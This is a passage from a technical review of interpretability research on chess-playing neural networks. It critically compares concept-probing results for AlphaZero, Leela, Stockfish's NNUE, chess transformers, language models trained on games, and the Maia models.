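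All eight concepts are also fairly concrete. None corresponds to the total Stockfish score, king safety, mobility, space or imbalance. The study therefore does not test several of the most interesting AlphaZero results, including the r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation and the scores that peak early and then fall sharply in later layers. The researchers also did not repeat the regression on the value head's output or look for patterns in the probes' worst errors.

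Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that they cannot map T30's checkpoints onto AlphaZero's, because the number of games behind each Leela checkpoint varies. The plots can show that check appears before queen threats in T30, but not that either appears at the same point in training as in AlphaZero. The choice of checkpoints also affects how sudden a rise in a score looks. The rise looks gradual if several checkpoints fall within a period of fast learning, and sudden if none do.

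The depth axis is easier to compare, as both networks have about 20 layers, but part of the agreement there follows from the shared architecture. Each filter in these networks covers 3 × 3 squares, so applying one moves information only one square in any direction. A residual block applies two in a row and extends the reach by two squares. An activation at one edge of the board can therefore depend on a piece at the opposite edge only after about four layers. McGrath and colleagues use this limit to explain why scores for threats rise gradually over AlphaZero's first layers, as a probe can detect close-range captures almost immediately but long-range ones only in later layers.

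T30 has the same limit, so if it learns to detect queen captures at all, the scores will tend to rise over the first few layers, however it was trained. The early part of that plot would look similar even if the two networks had little else in common. Shared features that the architecture doesn't dictate, such as a late fall in the score or a concept that neither network ever represents, would be stronger evidence. The eight concepts were not chosen to look for either.

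The study's controls are also weaker than the original ones. Hammersborg and Strümke kept the random labels but describe no probes on the raw input or on an untrained network. This is a serious omission, as their own 6 × 6 network shows. Without those controls, a high score for material advantage in T30 could come from information that the skip connections carry forward.

### A looser penalty on the probes

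Hammersborg and Strümke tried penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.001 and state that this is the procedure McGrath and colleagues used, but the AlphaZero preprint gives 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts. The main text of the PNAS article doesn't resolve the difference. It says only that McGrath and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, meaning by performance on positions outside the training set. The journal version of the Leela study repeats both the values and the claim. Hammersborg and Strümke may mean only that both studies tried several strengths and kept the best.

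The difference could be large. A probe whose weights are all zero outputs 0.5 for every position. On a balanced yes-or-no concept, its average squared error is 0.25, and it pays no penalty. Training looks for the smallest total of error and penalty, so the best probe's total can't exceed 0.25, and neither can its penalty alone:

λ(Σ|w_i| + |b|) ≤ 0.25

The weights of a probe can therefore add up to at most 2.5 when λ is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.01, and 250 when it is 0.001. The loosest limit on the Leela probes was ten times the loosest limit on the AlphaZero probes.

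A higher limit on a probe's total weight helps most with concepts that a network spreads over the board, such as queen captures. If the probe divides its weight evenly among the 64 squares, each square can get about 0.4 under a limit of 25 and nearly 4 under a limit of 250. T30 could therefore score higher than AlphaZero on a concept that both networks encode equally well, or score the same on a concept that T30 encodes less compactly.

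Even identical penalties might not constrain the probes equally. If one network's activations are typically twice as large as another's, its probe needs weights only half as large to produce the same output, so its penalty is half as large. McGrath and colleagues cap AlphaZero's activations at 15. Rescaling the activations before training the probes would remove the problem, but neither team describes doing this.

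It is hard to judge how much this changed the results, because the Leela study reports only the better of the two scores. Publishing the scores for 0.01 separately would help, since both teams used that value. The teams also selected the penalty differently. McGrath and colleagues chose it on one set of positions and measured the final score on another, while Hammersborg and Strümke reported the higher score from the same validation set they used to choose it. With only two values to choose from, the resulting bias would be tiny if the validation set were large, but the preprint does not give the number or source of the positions.

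Recalculating the scores with the formula printed in the paper could also give wrong results. In the preprint, the formula adds up the signed differences between prediction and label, so a perfect probe would score −1. Hammersborg and Strümke rewrote it for the journal so that a perfect probe scores 1, but a probe with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives also scores 1, because the errors cancel out. The formula also applies the cutoff of 0.5 to the weighted sum before the sigmoid, so the probe would predict that the concept is present only above a probability of about 62%. These are most likely notation errors, and the text describes ordinary accuracy corrected for guessing.

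### Whose mate threat?

The discrepancy over what "mate threat" means affects how to interpret a whole plot. In both the preprint and the PNAS article on AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues consistently use the term for a threat by the opponent.

Hammersborg and Strümke describe the concept in two ways in the Leela study. In the table of concepts, they define the function as "Checkmate is available", which most readers would take to mean that the player to move can give mate. In the caption to the corresponding plot, they write that the *opponent* is presenting the threat. The confusion goes back to their small-board study, where they use the same table entry and a caption about the opponent's mate, but discuss the concept as the player's own guaranteed win.

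These two functions can return opposite values for the same position. Suppose White is to move and can mate with a rook on the back rank, while Black threatens nothing. The first function returns 1 because the player to move has a mate available, but the function used for AlphaZero returns 0.

They also bear on different claims. If a player can give mate in one, the policy head should put a high probability on that move, so the information should become easier to read towards the end of any good network. Only the opponent's mate threat concerns a reply that hasn't happened yet. If the Leela probes tested for the player's own mate, that plot doesn't replicate the look-ahead result. The shape of the plot can't show which mate they tested for, because the score could rise through the network in either case.

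### Strength and training

Hammersborg and Strümke describe the Leela networks as having "comparable performance" to AlphaZero, but report no games between them. The tournament by Ruoss and colleagues included both engines, but its ratings apply only to the networks that played, so they don't show how strong the 12 checkpoints in the probing study are. The finished T30 networks are probably very strong, since the project set out to reproduce AlphaZero and largely succeeded, but the probing study does not measure how close they come to AlphaZero.

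Hammersborg and Strümke call T30 "open-source AlphaZero", in quotation marks, and *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes Leela as a whole in similar terms. The comparison is fair for the training method and for T30's architecture, but not for the project's later transformers, and even T30 went through a different course of training from AlphaZero.

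AlphaZero's training followed a fixed schedule. The self-play program switched to the newest weights every thousand steps, and McGrath and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, tenfold after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps. Leela depended on volunteers for its games, so the supply was less regular.

Differences in training settings can shift when a network learns a concept. McGrath and colleagues warn that AlphaZero would pick up familiar openings at a different point in training if the self-play program received new weights more or less often. A Leela network that learned a concept much earlier or later than AlphaZero would therefore not refute the original finding.

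Playing strength could be used to roughly match stages of training between AlphaZero and Leela's T30 run. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues had AlphaZero's checkpoints play each other from two sets of openings, with 1,000 games for each set. The checkpoint at 64,000 steps was 343 to 365 Elo points stronger than the one at 32,000, and the one at 128,000 was stronger by another 123 to 152 points. Someone with the T30 checkpoints could run similar matches and find where Leela's progress slows in the same way. The concepts that AlphaZero acquires while it is improving fastest should then appear in T30 at the corresponding stage. This would be a much more precise test than comparing the general shapes of two plots, though strength is an imperfect guide to what a network represents.

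### Tools for another attempt

Software for such a study has improved since 2023. Poupart (2024) released *LCZeroLens*, a code library for analysing Leela's networks with explanation methods. In later research on Leela, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders* looks for new strategic concepts in the network's activations, in combination with the search, rather than testing a list of human concepts. It does not repeat the AlphaZero probes.

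A fuller repetition could start from the public T30 checkpoints and the concept definitions in the AlphaZero preprint. It would add the Stockfish scores, use the original penalties, and include probes on the raw input and an untrained network. Comparing the results numerically with AlphaZero's would still be awkward. McGrath and colleagues deposited opening moves and simplified versions of the activations, but the papers show the probe scores as plots, so outsiders would have to estimate them from the images.

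## Does Stockfish's much smaller network represent the same concepts?

Leela's T30 networks share AlphaZero's architecture and training method, so probing them can't show whether the results depend on either. NNUE, the network inside Stockfish, differs in both. It is small and shallow, has no policy head, and learned from ready-made data instead of its own games. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed it in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. They used Stockfish 14.1, which could still evaluate a position with either NNUE or the older hand-coded function, and compared the two on the same positions.

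### How NNUE evaluates a position

Yu Nasu invented the design for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. When programmers moved it to Stockfish, the engine immediately gained about 80 Elo points. The network has to be fast because Stockfish searches so many positions.

NNUE's input is a list of tens of thousands of zeros and ones. Each entry stands for one king's square combined with the type, colour and square of one piece, such as a king on g1 and an enemy knight on e4. A position has at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 entries are 1 for each king.

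A wide linear layer then turns this list into a set of weighted sums. As almost every entry is 0, computing the sums only means adding up one column of weights for each piece on the board. After a move, the program subtracts the column for the piece's old square and adds the one for its new square, which is why the network is called "efficiently updatable". (A king move takes longer, because it changes every combination that involves that king.)

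The program limits the sums to a fixed range and passes them to one of eight small sub-networks. It chooses sub-network (n − 1)/4, rounded down, where n is the number of pieces, including kings. Sub-network 7 handles positions with 29 to 32 pieces, and sub-network 0 handles those with four or fewer. The chosen sub-network outputs a single number, and no part of the network outputs probabilities for moves. The network also learns a value for each piece on each square. These values go from the first layer straight to the output, so material can affect the final evaluation without passing through a sub-network.

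### Probing the input and the first layer

Pálsson and Björnsson sampled 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela. The Stockfish project lists this dataset as good training material for NNUE, so the network may have trained on some of the same positions. They computed the terms of Stockfish's hand-coded evaluation for each position and trained linear probes to predict eight of them. Most of these eight terms have counterparts in the AlphaZero study. One exception is "winnable", which lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win, such as queen against rook.

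The probes use ridge regression, which minimises

Σ(c − w·z − b)² + αΣw_i²

where c is the concept's value, z is the list of inputs or activations, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Pálsson and Björnsson tried ten strengths between 0.01 and 1,000. Squaring the weights makes many small weights cheap, so a ridge probe can draw on a large number of activations at once, whereas the L1 penalty in the AlphaZero study pushed most weights to zero. To score a probe, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation: they split the data into five parts, trained on four, measured r² on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

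The probing covered only the input and the first layer. In later layers, the information is more compressed and takes one of eight paths, so a single probe would be hard to interpret.

All eight concepts were easier to decode after the first layer than from the input. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) notes that material had the highest score (r²) in the first layer, and threats and king safety had the lowest. The score for winnable more than quadrupled, so it was below 0.25 on the input, since r² can't exceed 1. The score for space, which estimates how many central squares a side controls safely, hardly rose.

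Pálsson and Björnsson take the general increase to mean that the network learns to represent these concepts. That needs some qualification, because the first layer is linear. A weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum of the original inputs, so anything a linear probe can compute from the layer's raw output, it can also compute from the input. Only the clipping that follows the layer can make a concept linearly decodable when it wasn't already, and Pálsson and Björnsson do not specify whether the probes read the activations before or after clipping.

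The scores could rise even without clipping, because the input is hard to learn from. A probe on the input must learn the value of a queen on d5 separately for each square the king could be on, and many of these combinations are rare in 100,000 positions. If the trained layer already represents these combinations similarly, its probe needs far fewer examples. The network would then have learned something useful about chess without computing the concept. Probing an untrained copy would help separate what the network learned from the effect of the probe having fewer weights to fit, but the study does not include this control.

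Pálsson and Björnsson also trained probes separately for each of the eight ranges of piece counts. They could decode material well throughout. Winnable and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop from promoting) became easier to decode as pieces left the board, which they interpret as these concepts becoming more relevant to the model. However, the first layer applies the same weights to every position and comes before the split into sub-networks, so the changes in probe performance must come from the positions. Passed pawns, for example, matter more in endgames, so their score probably varies more there and gives a probe more to predict.

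### How much of NNUE's evaluation the old concepts explain

To see how the concepts relate to NNUE's output, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a linear model that predicts its evaluation from all 13 hand-coded terms. The r² was 0.497, so the terms explain just under half of the variance. As a check, they did the same for the hand-coded evaluation, which is the sum of those terms, and got an r² of 0.999.

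The other half could still consist of ideas that human players already have. NNUE could use the same terms non-linearly, such as by giving less weight to an extra pawn when the enemy king is exposed. It could also have a better version of a term than the one the programmers wrote.

The researchers then divided the explained variance among the terms using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A term's Shapley value is the average increase in r² when it is added to the model, taken over every order in which the terms could be added. Suppose that material alone explains 0.5 of the variance, mobility alone explains 0.3, and the two together explain 0.6. Material adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. Mobility adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. Thirteen terms can be added in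 over six billion orders, so the researchers averaged over a random sample of them.

The table gives the values for the eight probed terms. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show each value as a share of the total for all 13 terms.

| Term | Hand-coded evaluation | NNUE | Share, hand-coded | Share, NNUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 57% | 55% |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 15% | 25% |
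| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 5% | 7% |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 8% | 5% |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 4% | 3% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 9% | 3% |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 1% | 1% |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 | 1% | Under 1% |

The absolute Shapley values in the NNUE column are doubtful. Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full model, as they do for the hand-coded evaluation, but the NNUE values add up to 0.749 instead of 0.497, and the paper gives no explanation.

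The low value for king safety holds despite this problem. Its value of 0.019 is 2.5% of 0.749 and 3.8% of 0.497, and both percentages are less than half of its 8.6% share in the hand-coded evaluation. The conclusion that NNUE puts less weight on material is less certain, because material's value falls from 0.573 to 0.412 but its share of the total barely changes.

A high Shapley value also doesn't show that NNUE uses a term. Winnable has a higher Shapley value for NNUE than for the hand-coded evaluation, but a lower weight in the linear model. This can happen because a Shapley value counts what a term shares with other terms, while a weight measures the term's effect with the others held constant. Winnable scales down an existing advantage, so it is bound to overlap with material.

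Pálsson and Björnsson point out that the concept "winnable" gained much from the first layer and has a high Shapley value, while "space" gained little and has the lowest Shapley value of the eight concepts. They call this contrast interesting, but it is based on only two concepts. In later tests that Pálsson summarises, probe scores also correlated only moderately with importance.

### Concept by concept against AlphaZero

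The two networks are most similar in how they value the pieces. Pálsson and Björnsson predicted NNUE's evaluation from the differences in piece counts and divided each weight by the pawn's. The resulting piece values were close to the conventional ones and slightly lower than those of the hand-coded evaluation. McGrath and colleagues had obtained similar values from AlphaZero's value head, minimising absolute error because squared error gave values that were too low. Pálsson and Björnsson tried both and also found slightly lower values with squared error, but this did not change how NNUE compared with the hand-coded evaluation.

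Probes also decode material from both networks, although in AlphaZero the score for material difference drops in the later layers. Pálsson and Björnsson probed NNUE at a point that has no equivalent of those layers, so their study can't confirm or contradict the drop.

Some simpler concepts affect NNUE's evaluation in line with standard chess advice. The bishop pair, connected rooks, control of an open file and doubled pawns in the opponent's position all raise the evaluation when the other concepts stay the same. For a replication, Pálsson's published code is a better source of definitions than the paper's table, which mistakenly describes the doubled-pawn concept as having a bishop pair.

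Neither network's representation of threats fully matches Stockfish's formula. In AlphaZero, the probe score for threats rises early and then falls sharply, and in NNUE it is among the lowest. Like AlphaZero, NNUE may detect threats well but weigh them differently from the formula.

The results for space seem to differ between the two networks. Space was one of the first concepts to get a significant weight in the model that predicts AlphaZero's value head, but it contributes almost nothing to the model for NNUE. However, the AlphaZero model included six terms and the NNUE model 13, and some of the additional terms could account for what space would otherwise explain.

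Stockfish's hand-coded formula for king safety became a useful predictor of AlphaZero's value head during training, but it does little to predict NNUE's evaluation and is hard to decode from NNUE's first layer. Pálsson and Björnsson argue that this is because NNUE evaluates king safety better than the formula does, not because it neglects king safety. In positions where NNUE and Stockfish's hand-coded evaluation disagreed about which side had a clear advantage, they found that the hand-coded evaluation often overestimated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately. In two published examples, the hand-coded evaluation favours the attacker mainly because of king safety, while NNUE correctly gives the defender a slight edge.

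These examples show that NNUE can evaluate some attacks more accurately than the formula does, but it could do so without a separate representation of king safety. Pálsson and Björnsson call for more intricate concepts to investigate this. Their explanation would be much stronger if a revised king-safety formula predicted NNUE's evaluation better and was also easier to decode from its activations.

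The range of the output could also contribute to the contrast with AlphaZero. AlphaZero's value stays between −1 and 1, so once a side is clearly winning, another rook changes it very little. Stockfish's evaluation keeps growing with the material advantage, so lopsided positions account for more of its variance, which leaves less for subtle terms such as king safety to explain.

### Why the scores cannot be compared directly

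If a concept had an r² of 0.7 in one study and 0.5 in the other, the gap could have several causes besides differences between the networks. The AlphaZero probes were limited to a few activations, while the NNUE probes could use many. The positions came from human games in one study and from a Leela dataset in the other, and r² depends on how much a concept varies among the positions. The layers don't correspond either, because AlphaZero has 20 main layers and the NNUE probes stop after one.

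Even concepts with the same name differ, because McGrath and colleagues took their definitions from Stockfish 8 and Pálsson and Björnsson took theirs from Stockfish 14.1. Stockfish's programmers had years between those versions to revise the formulas. A fair comparison would use the same formulas, type of probe and positions for both networks, which requires access to AlphaZero's weights.

The NNUE study also examines only the finished network, so it doesn't show when the concepts appear during training. Pálsson considers the timing less relevant for Stockfish, because its network learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't have to discover new kinds of positions by playing.

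NNUE could have learned its representation of material from the older Stockfish evaluations it trained on. But that doesn't explain well why NNUE differs from the hand-coded formula on king safety.

### Tactics without a policy head

The positions on which the two evaluations disagreed also bear on how a network learns to recognise tactics. In one, White's knight can move to f6 and attack both Black's king and a rook. In another, Black wins because a pawn will promote with check. NNUE favours the right side in both without any search, while the hand-coded evaluation needs a search to do so.

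McGrath and colleagues linked AlphaZero's tactical knowledge, such as the mate-threat concept, to the training of its policy head. Pálsson and Björnsson object that NNUE has similar knowledge although it never learned a policy.

Their result shows that a network can acquire some tactical knowledge without policy training. Policy training may still have contributed to AlphaZero's knowledge, since two networks can learn the same thing for different reasons. Both training methods may also teach a network to reproduce the results of a search, whether moves or evaluations. When a strong engine searches a position before scoring it, a fork that wins a rook two moves later raises the score. Recognising forks therefore helps a network predict such scores, just as it helps AlphaZero predict the moves its search selects.

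The evidence for tactics in NNUE is also of a different kind. McGrath and colleagues decoded mate threats from AlphaZero's activations, whereas Pálsson and Björnsson inspected NNUE's final evaluations by hand. They don't report how many positions they examined or how often NNUE was right, and they selected positions where the two evaluations clashed. White might also get a good score in the fork position for a reason other than the fork. A simple test would be to move the rook to a square where the knight couldn't attack it and check whether the evaluation drops by about the value of a rook.

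NNUE probably detects forks after the point where the probes read it, so the low probe score for threats is consistent with the tactical examples. Each input pairs a king with one other piece. The first layer's sums can therefore register that a knight is one move away from giving check, but a fork depends on the positions of the king, the knight and the rook together, which no weighted sum of pairs can capture exactly. The clipping and the sub-networks can combine the pairs, but Pálsson and Björnsson did not probe the sub-networks.

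## What do probes find in chess transformers and in networks trained on human games?

A transformer produces a separate activation vector for each part of its input. A researcher can probe one vector, all of them or their average, and this choice affects most of the results on chess transformers. Leela's transformers, like AlphaZero, learned from self-play games. Most of the transformers that researchers have probed for human concepts learned from engine evaluations or human games instead, so they differ from AlphaZero in several ways.

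### How a transformer reads a position

A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. The layer adds the results to the token's list. AlphaZero's residual blocks also add their results to their input, but each block moves information at most two squares. Attention can connect opposite corners of the board in a single layer, so a transformer's third layer doesn't correspond to any AlphaZero block.

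In *Chessformer*, the design used for Maia-3 and a recent Leela network, each of the 64 squares is a token. Each token includes, among other things, the piece on that square in the current position and in the seven before it. The transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues instead reads 77 tokens of FEN, a standard line of text that describes the board square by square and then adds details such as castling rights. The network treats the 64 square tokens as points on a line. *Chessformer* criticises this because it places two opposite corners as far apart as possible, even though a bishop can move between them in one move.

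Language models trained on game transcripts receive only the moves, as text, and have to work out where the pieces are.

### Six strategic concepts in a large transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer, which has 270 million weights. They describe it as having 18 layers and 79 tokens, with 1,024 activations per token in each layer. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The network evaluates one candidate move at a time, so its input includes that move as well as the FEN text. The researchers recorded the activations for the move the network chose.

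Their concepts come from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts selected and labelled by theme. They used six themes: open files and diagonals, knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away), advances of the a-, b- and c-pawns, advances of the f-, g- and h-pawns, control of the centre, and pawn play in the centre. McGrath and colleagues could compute their concepts for any position, but labelling positions by these themes takes an expert's judgement, so the samples are much smaller.

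The second set of positions comes from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. The set contains 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each theme, labelled by experts rated above 2200.

The study uses three kinds of probe. The first, a concept vector v, should give a higher weighted sum to a position with the concept than to one without it. Training minimises

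λΣ|v_i| + average of max(0, v·r⁻ − v·r⁺)

over pairs of positions, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the activations of the move token with and without the concept. Neither term can be negative, and a v of all zeros makes both of them zero, so the printed formula is minimised by a probe that distinguishes nothing. The researchers' code must avoid this somehow, since the published scores are well above chance. Anyone repeating the study should work from the code.

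The second probe is logistic regression on the same token, again with an L1 penalty. The third uses all 79 tokens. It combines them into a single vector of 1,024 numbers, with one weight per token, then applies a ReLU and a final weighted sum.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for probes trained on standard chess and tested on either kind of position. The study doesn't specify which layer these figures come from.

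| Theme | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic, standard | Logistic, Chess960 | All tokens, standard | All tokens, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-, b-, c-pawn advances | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 |
| f-, g-, h-pawn advances | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 59.2 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 57.2 | 51.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 | 62.3 | 53.1 |
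| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 53.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 66.8 | 56.7 |

On standard chess, concept vectors average 82% and logistic regression averages 77%, but the two scores may measure different things. A concept vector has no cutoff for classifying a single position, so its natural score is the share of pairs of positions it orders correctly, which is an easier task than classifying positions one at a time. If the weighted sums for positions with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that orders 82% of pairs correctly will classify only about 74% of single positions correctly. The difference in scoring alone could therefore explain the gap.

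The probe that reads all tokens scores 12 to 17 points below logistic regression on standard chess, despite having more information. It could copy the logistic probe by putting all its weight on the move token and using a constant large enough that the ReLU clips nothing, though this would incur a large penalty. Its low scores therefore reflect how hard it is to train this probe on so few positions, and are little evidence of what the other tokens contain.

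### The drop on Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 10–20% on Chess960 and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their table, however, the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. As a share of the original accuracy, the largest drop is 15%.

Accuracy falls for every theme and every probe, so the effect is probably real, although the probes share the same positions, so they don't confirm it independently. The individual figures are imprecise. If a test used 40 positions with a theme and 40 without, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, more than the average drop.

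The cause of the drop is also uncertain. The network plays much worse at Chess960, which fits the memorisation account, but the probe was also trained on standard positions. If, for example, standard positions with a knight outpost usually have a castled king as well, the probe may rely on the king's position and fail when the king is elsewhere, even if the network represents outposts well. Running the same probes on the raw board would help, because a similar drop there would point to the positions rather than the network. The study includes neither this control nor an untrained copy of the network.

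Probes trained and tested only on Chess960 often score even lower. With logistic regression, all six themes score lower than when the probe was trained on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to parse. A simpler explanation is that the probe had only 240 training positions, far fewer than its 1,024 weights, so it could fit chance patterns even with the L1 penalty.

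Training on both sets brought the average for concept vectors back to 83%, but the study doesn't give separate scores for each type of position. Scores for Chess960 alone would show whether a single probe works on both types.

### Do concepts fade in the deeper layers?

The study claims that human concepts fade in the network's deeper layers. The better probes reach 70–85% accuracy in layers 2 to 5 but typically only 50–65% by layer 15, where guessing would give about 50%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the early layers as human-like and the late ones as "alien", and see a conflict between playing strength and human concepts. However, they compare layers within one network. They would need to compare weaker and stronger networks to show that stronger play comes with less human-like representations.

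All six themes decline here, whereas most AlphaZero concepts levelled off and stayed readable. AlphaZero's late drops for threats, material difference and imbalance look similar, but they were exceptions. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, AlphaZero's bishop pair is clearest in the middle to late layers. Three of the six themes concern pawns, so the closest parallel is Leela's T30, where pawn concepts scored higher in early layers.

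The choice of token could produce a decline by itself. The AlphaZero probes read the activations for the whole board, while two of the three probes here read only the move token. By the late layers, that token has to hold an estimate of the winning chances after the move. Information about outposts could disappear from it but remain on the square tokens. The third probe also reads the square tokens, and its performance declines too, but it starts so close to chance that this is weak evidence.

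The move token also raises doubts about the high scores in the early layers, because it contains the move. If experts labelled a position "f-, g- and h-pawn advances" and the network's move was an f-pawn push, a probe could predict the theme from the move alone. The same applies to a knight moving to an outpost. Control of the centre, the theme least tied to a particular kind of move, has the lowest accuracy on standard chess with all three probes. Prediction from the move would also explain the decline in scores, as later layers replace the move's identity with its value. A probe given only the chosen move would test this explanation directly.

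Small samples alone are less likely to produce a steady decline in accuracy from early to late layers, because every layer was tested on the same positions, but they could exaggerate one. If a concept accounts for much of the variation in early activations but little in later ones, a probe may need thousands of examples to find it in the later layers. Retraining the probes on half the positions would show whether accuracy falls more in the late layers than in the early ones.

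### Language models trained on game transcripts

An earlier study had far more data and better controls, but tested simpler concepts. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two language models on 16 million human games from Lichess. One had 8 layers and 25 million weights, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Each learned to predict the next character in the text of a game, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

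For each square, Karvonen trained a linear probe to choose among 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six types of piece in either colour. The networks receive a list of moves, so a high score means that the network has converted the moves into a position. The test would be trivial in AlphaZero, which receives the board as input. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that the networks had not seen and tested them on another 10,000.

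| Network | Contents of a square | Player's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Probes on untrained networks score 75%, partly because many squares are usually empty, so they are easy to guess. That score means an average of 16 wrong squares per board, compared with about one wrong square every two to four boards for the trained networks.

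The skill probe was trained to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, using moves 25 to 35 of the game. The networks received no ratings, but knowing how well someone plays helps to predict their next move. Karvonen first had the probe predict the rating itself. Its average error was 150 points, but a probe on a random network also had a fairly low error, 215 points, because most players in the sample had similar ratings.

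Karvonen tested whether the networks used the board information by subtracting the probe's direction for a piece from the activations, as if deleting the piece, and checking whether the next moves were legal on a board without it. The edit raised the share of legal moves from about 41% to 92% in the larger network and 90% in the smaller one, but it also blurred the positions of other pieces.

This is also the clearest case of the same probe working on two chess networks. The 8-layer network's board representation was most accurate at layer 6, and the 16-layer network did not reach similar accuracy until layer 12. Both layers are three quarters of the way through their networks, which suggests that relative depth is a better basis for comparison than layer number. But the two networks had the same developer and training data, so the result is weak evidence about networks from different projects.

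Both models play at a modest level, roughly 1270 and 1400 Elo. These ratings follow from their scores of 46% and 64% against Stockfish's weakest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo.

Later research, including a 2025 workshop paper by Aaron Mei, has moved from whether such networks represent the board to how they compute it. *Chessformer* cites Mei and Karvonen as evidence that networks that take moves as input rebuild the whole board at every token, and describes this as wasteful. Karvonen and colleagues later used board games to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

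### Maia-2 at different skill levels

Maia-2 imitates human players at a rating the user chooses, using the same weights for every rating. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained it on 169 million Lichess games. Its 12 convolutional blocks turn the board into eight grids, and each grid becomes a token for two attention blocks. The rating enters only in the attention blocks.

Tang and colleagues followed the AlphaZero method fairly closely. Using 500,000 Lichess positions, they trained sparse linear probes for graded concepts and logistic regression probes for yes-or-no concepts on the network's activations before and after the attention blocks. After the attention blocks, scores for Stockfish's total evaluation and its piece bonuses and penalties rose with the rating setting, while scores for having two bishops and for being able to capture the queen hardly changed. They also report that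 scores were lower after the attention blocks than before them, and suggest that the network may be adjusting for human imperfection. As with AlphaZero's late drops, the information could also have changed into a form that a linear probe can't detect.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) probed Maia-2 for 172 yes-or-no concepts. They chose positions where the network blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. For each concept, they trained probes on up to 5,000 positions with the concept and an equal number without it, using activations averaged over the eight tokens. Mean accuracy was 96.0% after the first attention block and 95.9% after the second, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate when tested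 at the lowest.

The two studies are compatible. The scores that rose with the rating were for Stockfish's evaluations, which involve judgement. The 172 concepts are facts about the current board, and Tang and colleagues also found little change for facts of that kind.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because a much simpler probe could come close to it on most of the concepts. Of the 172 concepts, 128 are about whether a particular square holds a piece with more attackers than defenders. If the opponent has 12 pieces left, a given square holds one of them about 19% of the time. A probe that checked only whether an enemy piece stands there would get every positive and about 81% of ordinary negatives right, for an accuracy of roughly 91%. Jiao and colleagues don't describe probing the raw board or an untrained network, which would show how much the trained network adds.

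The architecture also favours stability, because the convolutional blocks run before the rating enters and the attention blocks add to their output without replacing it. Probes should therefore be able to read the facts computed by the convolutional blocks at every rating setting.

Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the activations at weaker settings could support better moves. For each of 71 concepts, they retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, on positions where the best move addresses the concept. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The activations therefore contain enough information to find the move, but this doesn't show that the original network uses the concept, because the new layer was trained on the right answers. The researchers found more direct evidence by using a sparse autoencoder to identify features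 associated with a concept and then amplifying them. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

The main lesson for replication is that a network can play like a beginner or a strong club player, with the same weights and almost identical probe scores. Two networks with matching scores could therefore differ greatly in how they use the information they represent.

### Features in Maia-3

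*Chessformer* contains no concept probes for Maia-3 or Leela. Instead, its researchers trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on two middle layers of an early Maia-3 checkpoint and looked at the squares where each feature was most active. They annotated an arbitrary sample, the first 20 features from each layer. In the first of the two layers, they could describe 18 of the 20, including one that marks an enemy king in danger of back-rank mate and another that marks a knight or bishop at the edge of the board that is pinned to a rook. In the second layer, they marked at least four as uninterpretable.

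These descriptions are based on the positions that activate a feature most strongly. They don't show whether the feature responds to every back-rank threat or only to the obvious ones, and they don't include a score to compare with AlphaZero's. A researcher could get a score by writing the description as a function and measuring how well the feature predicts its output.

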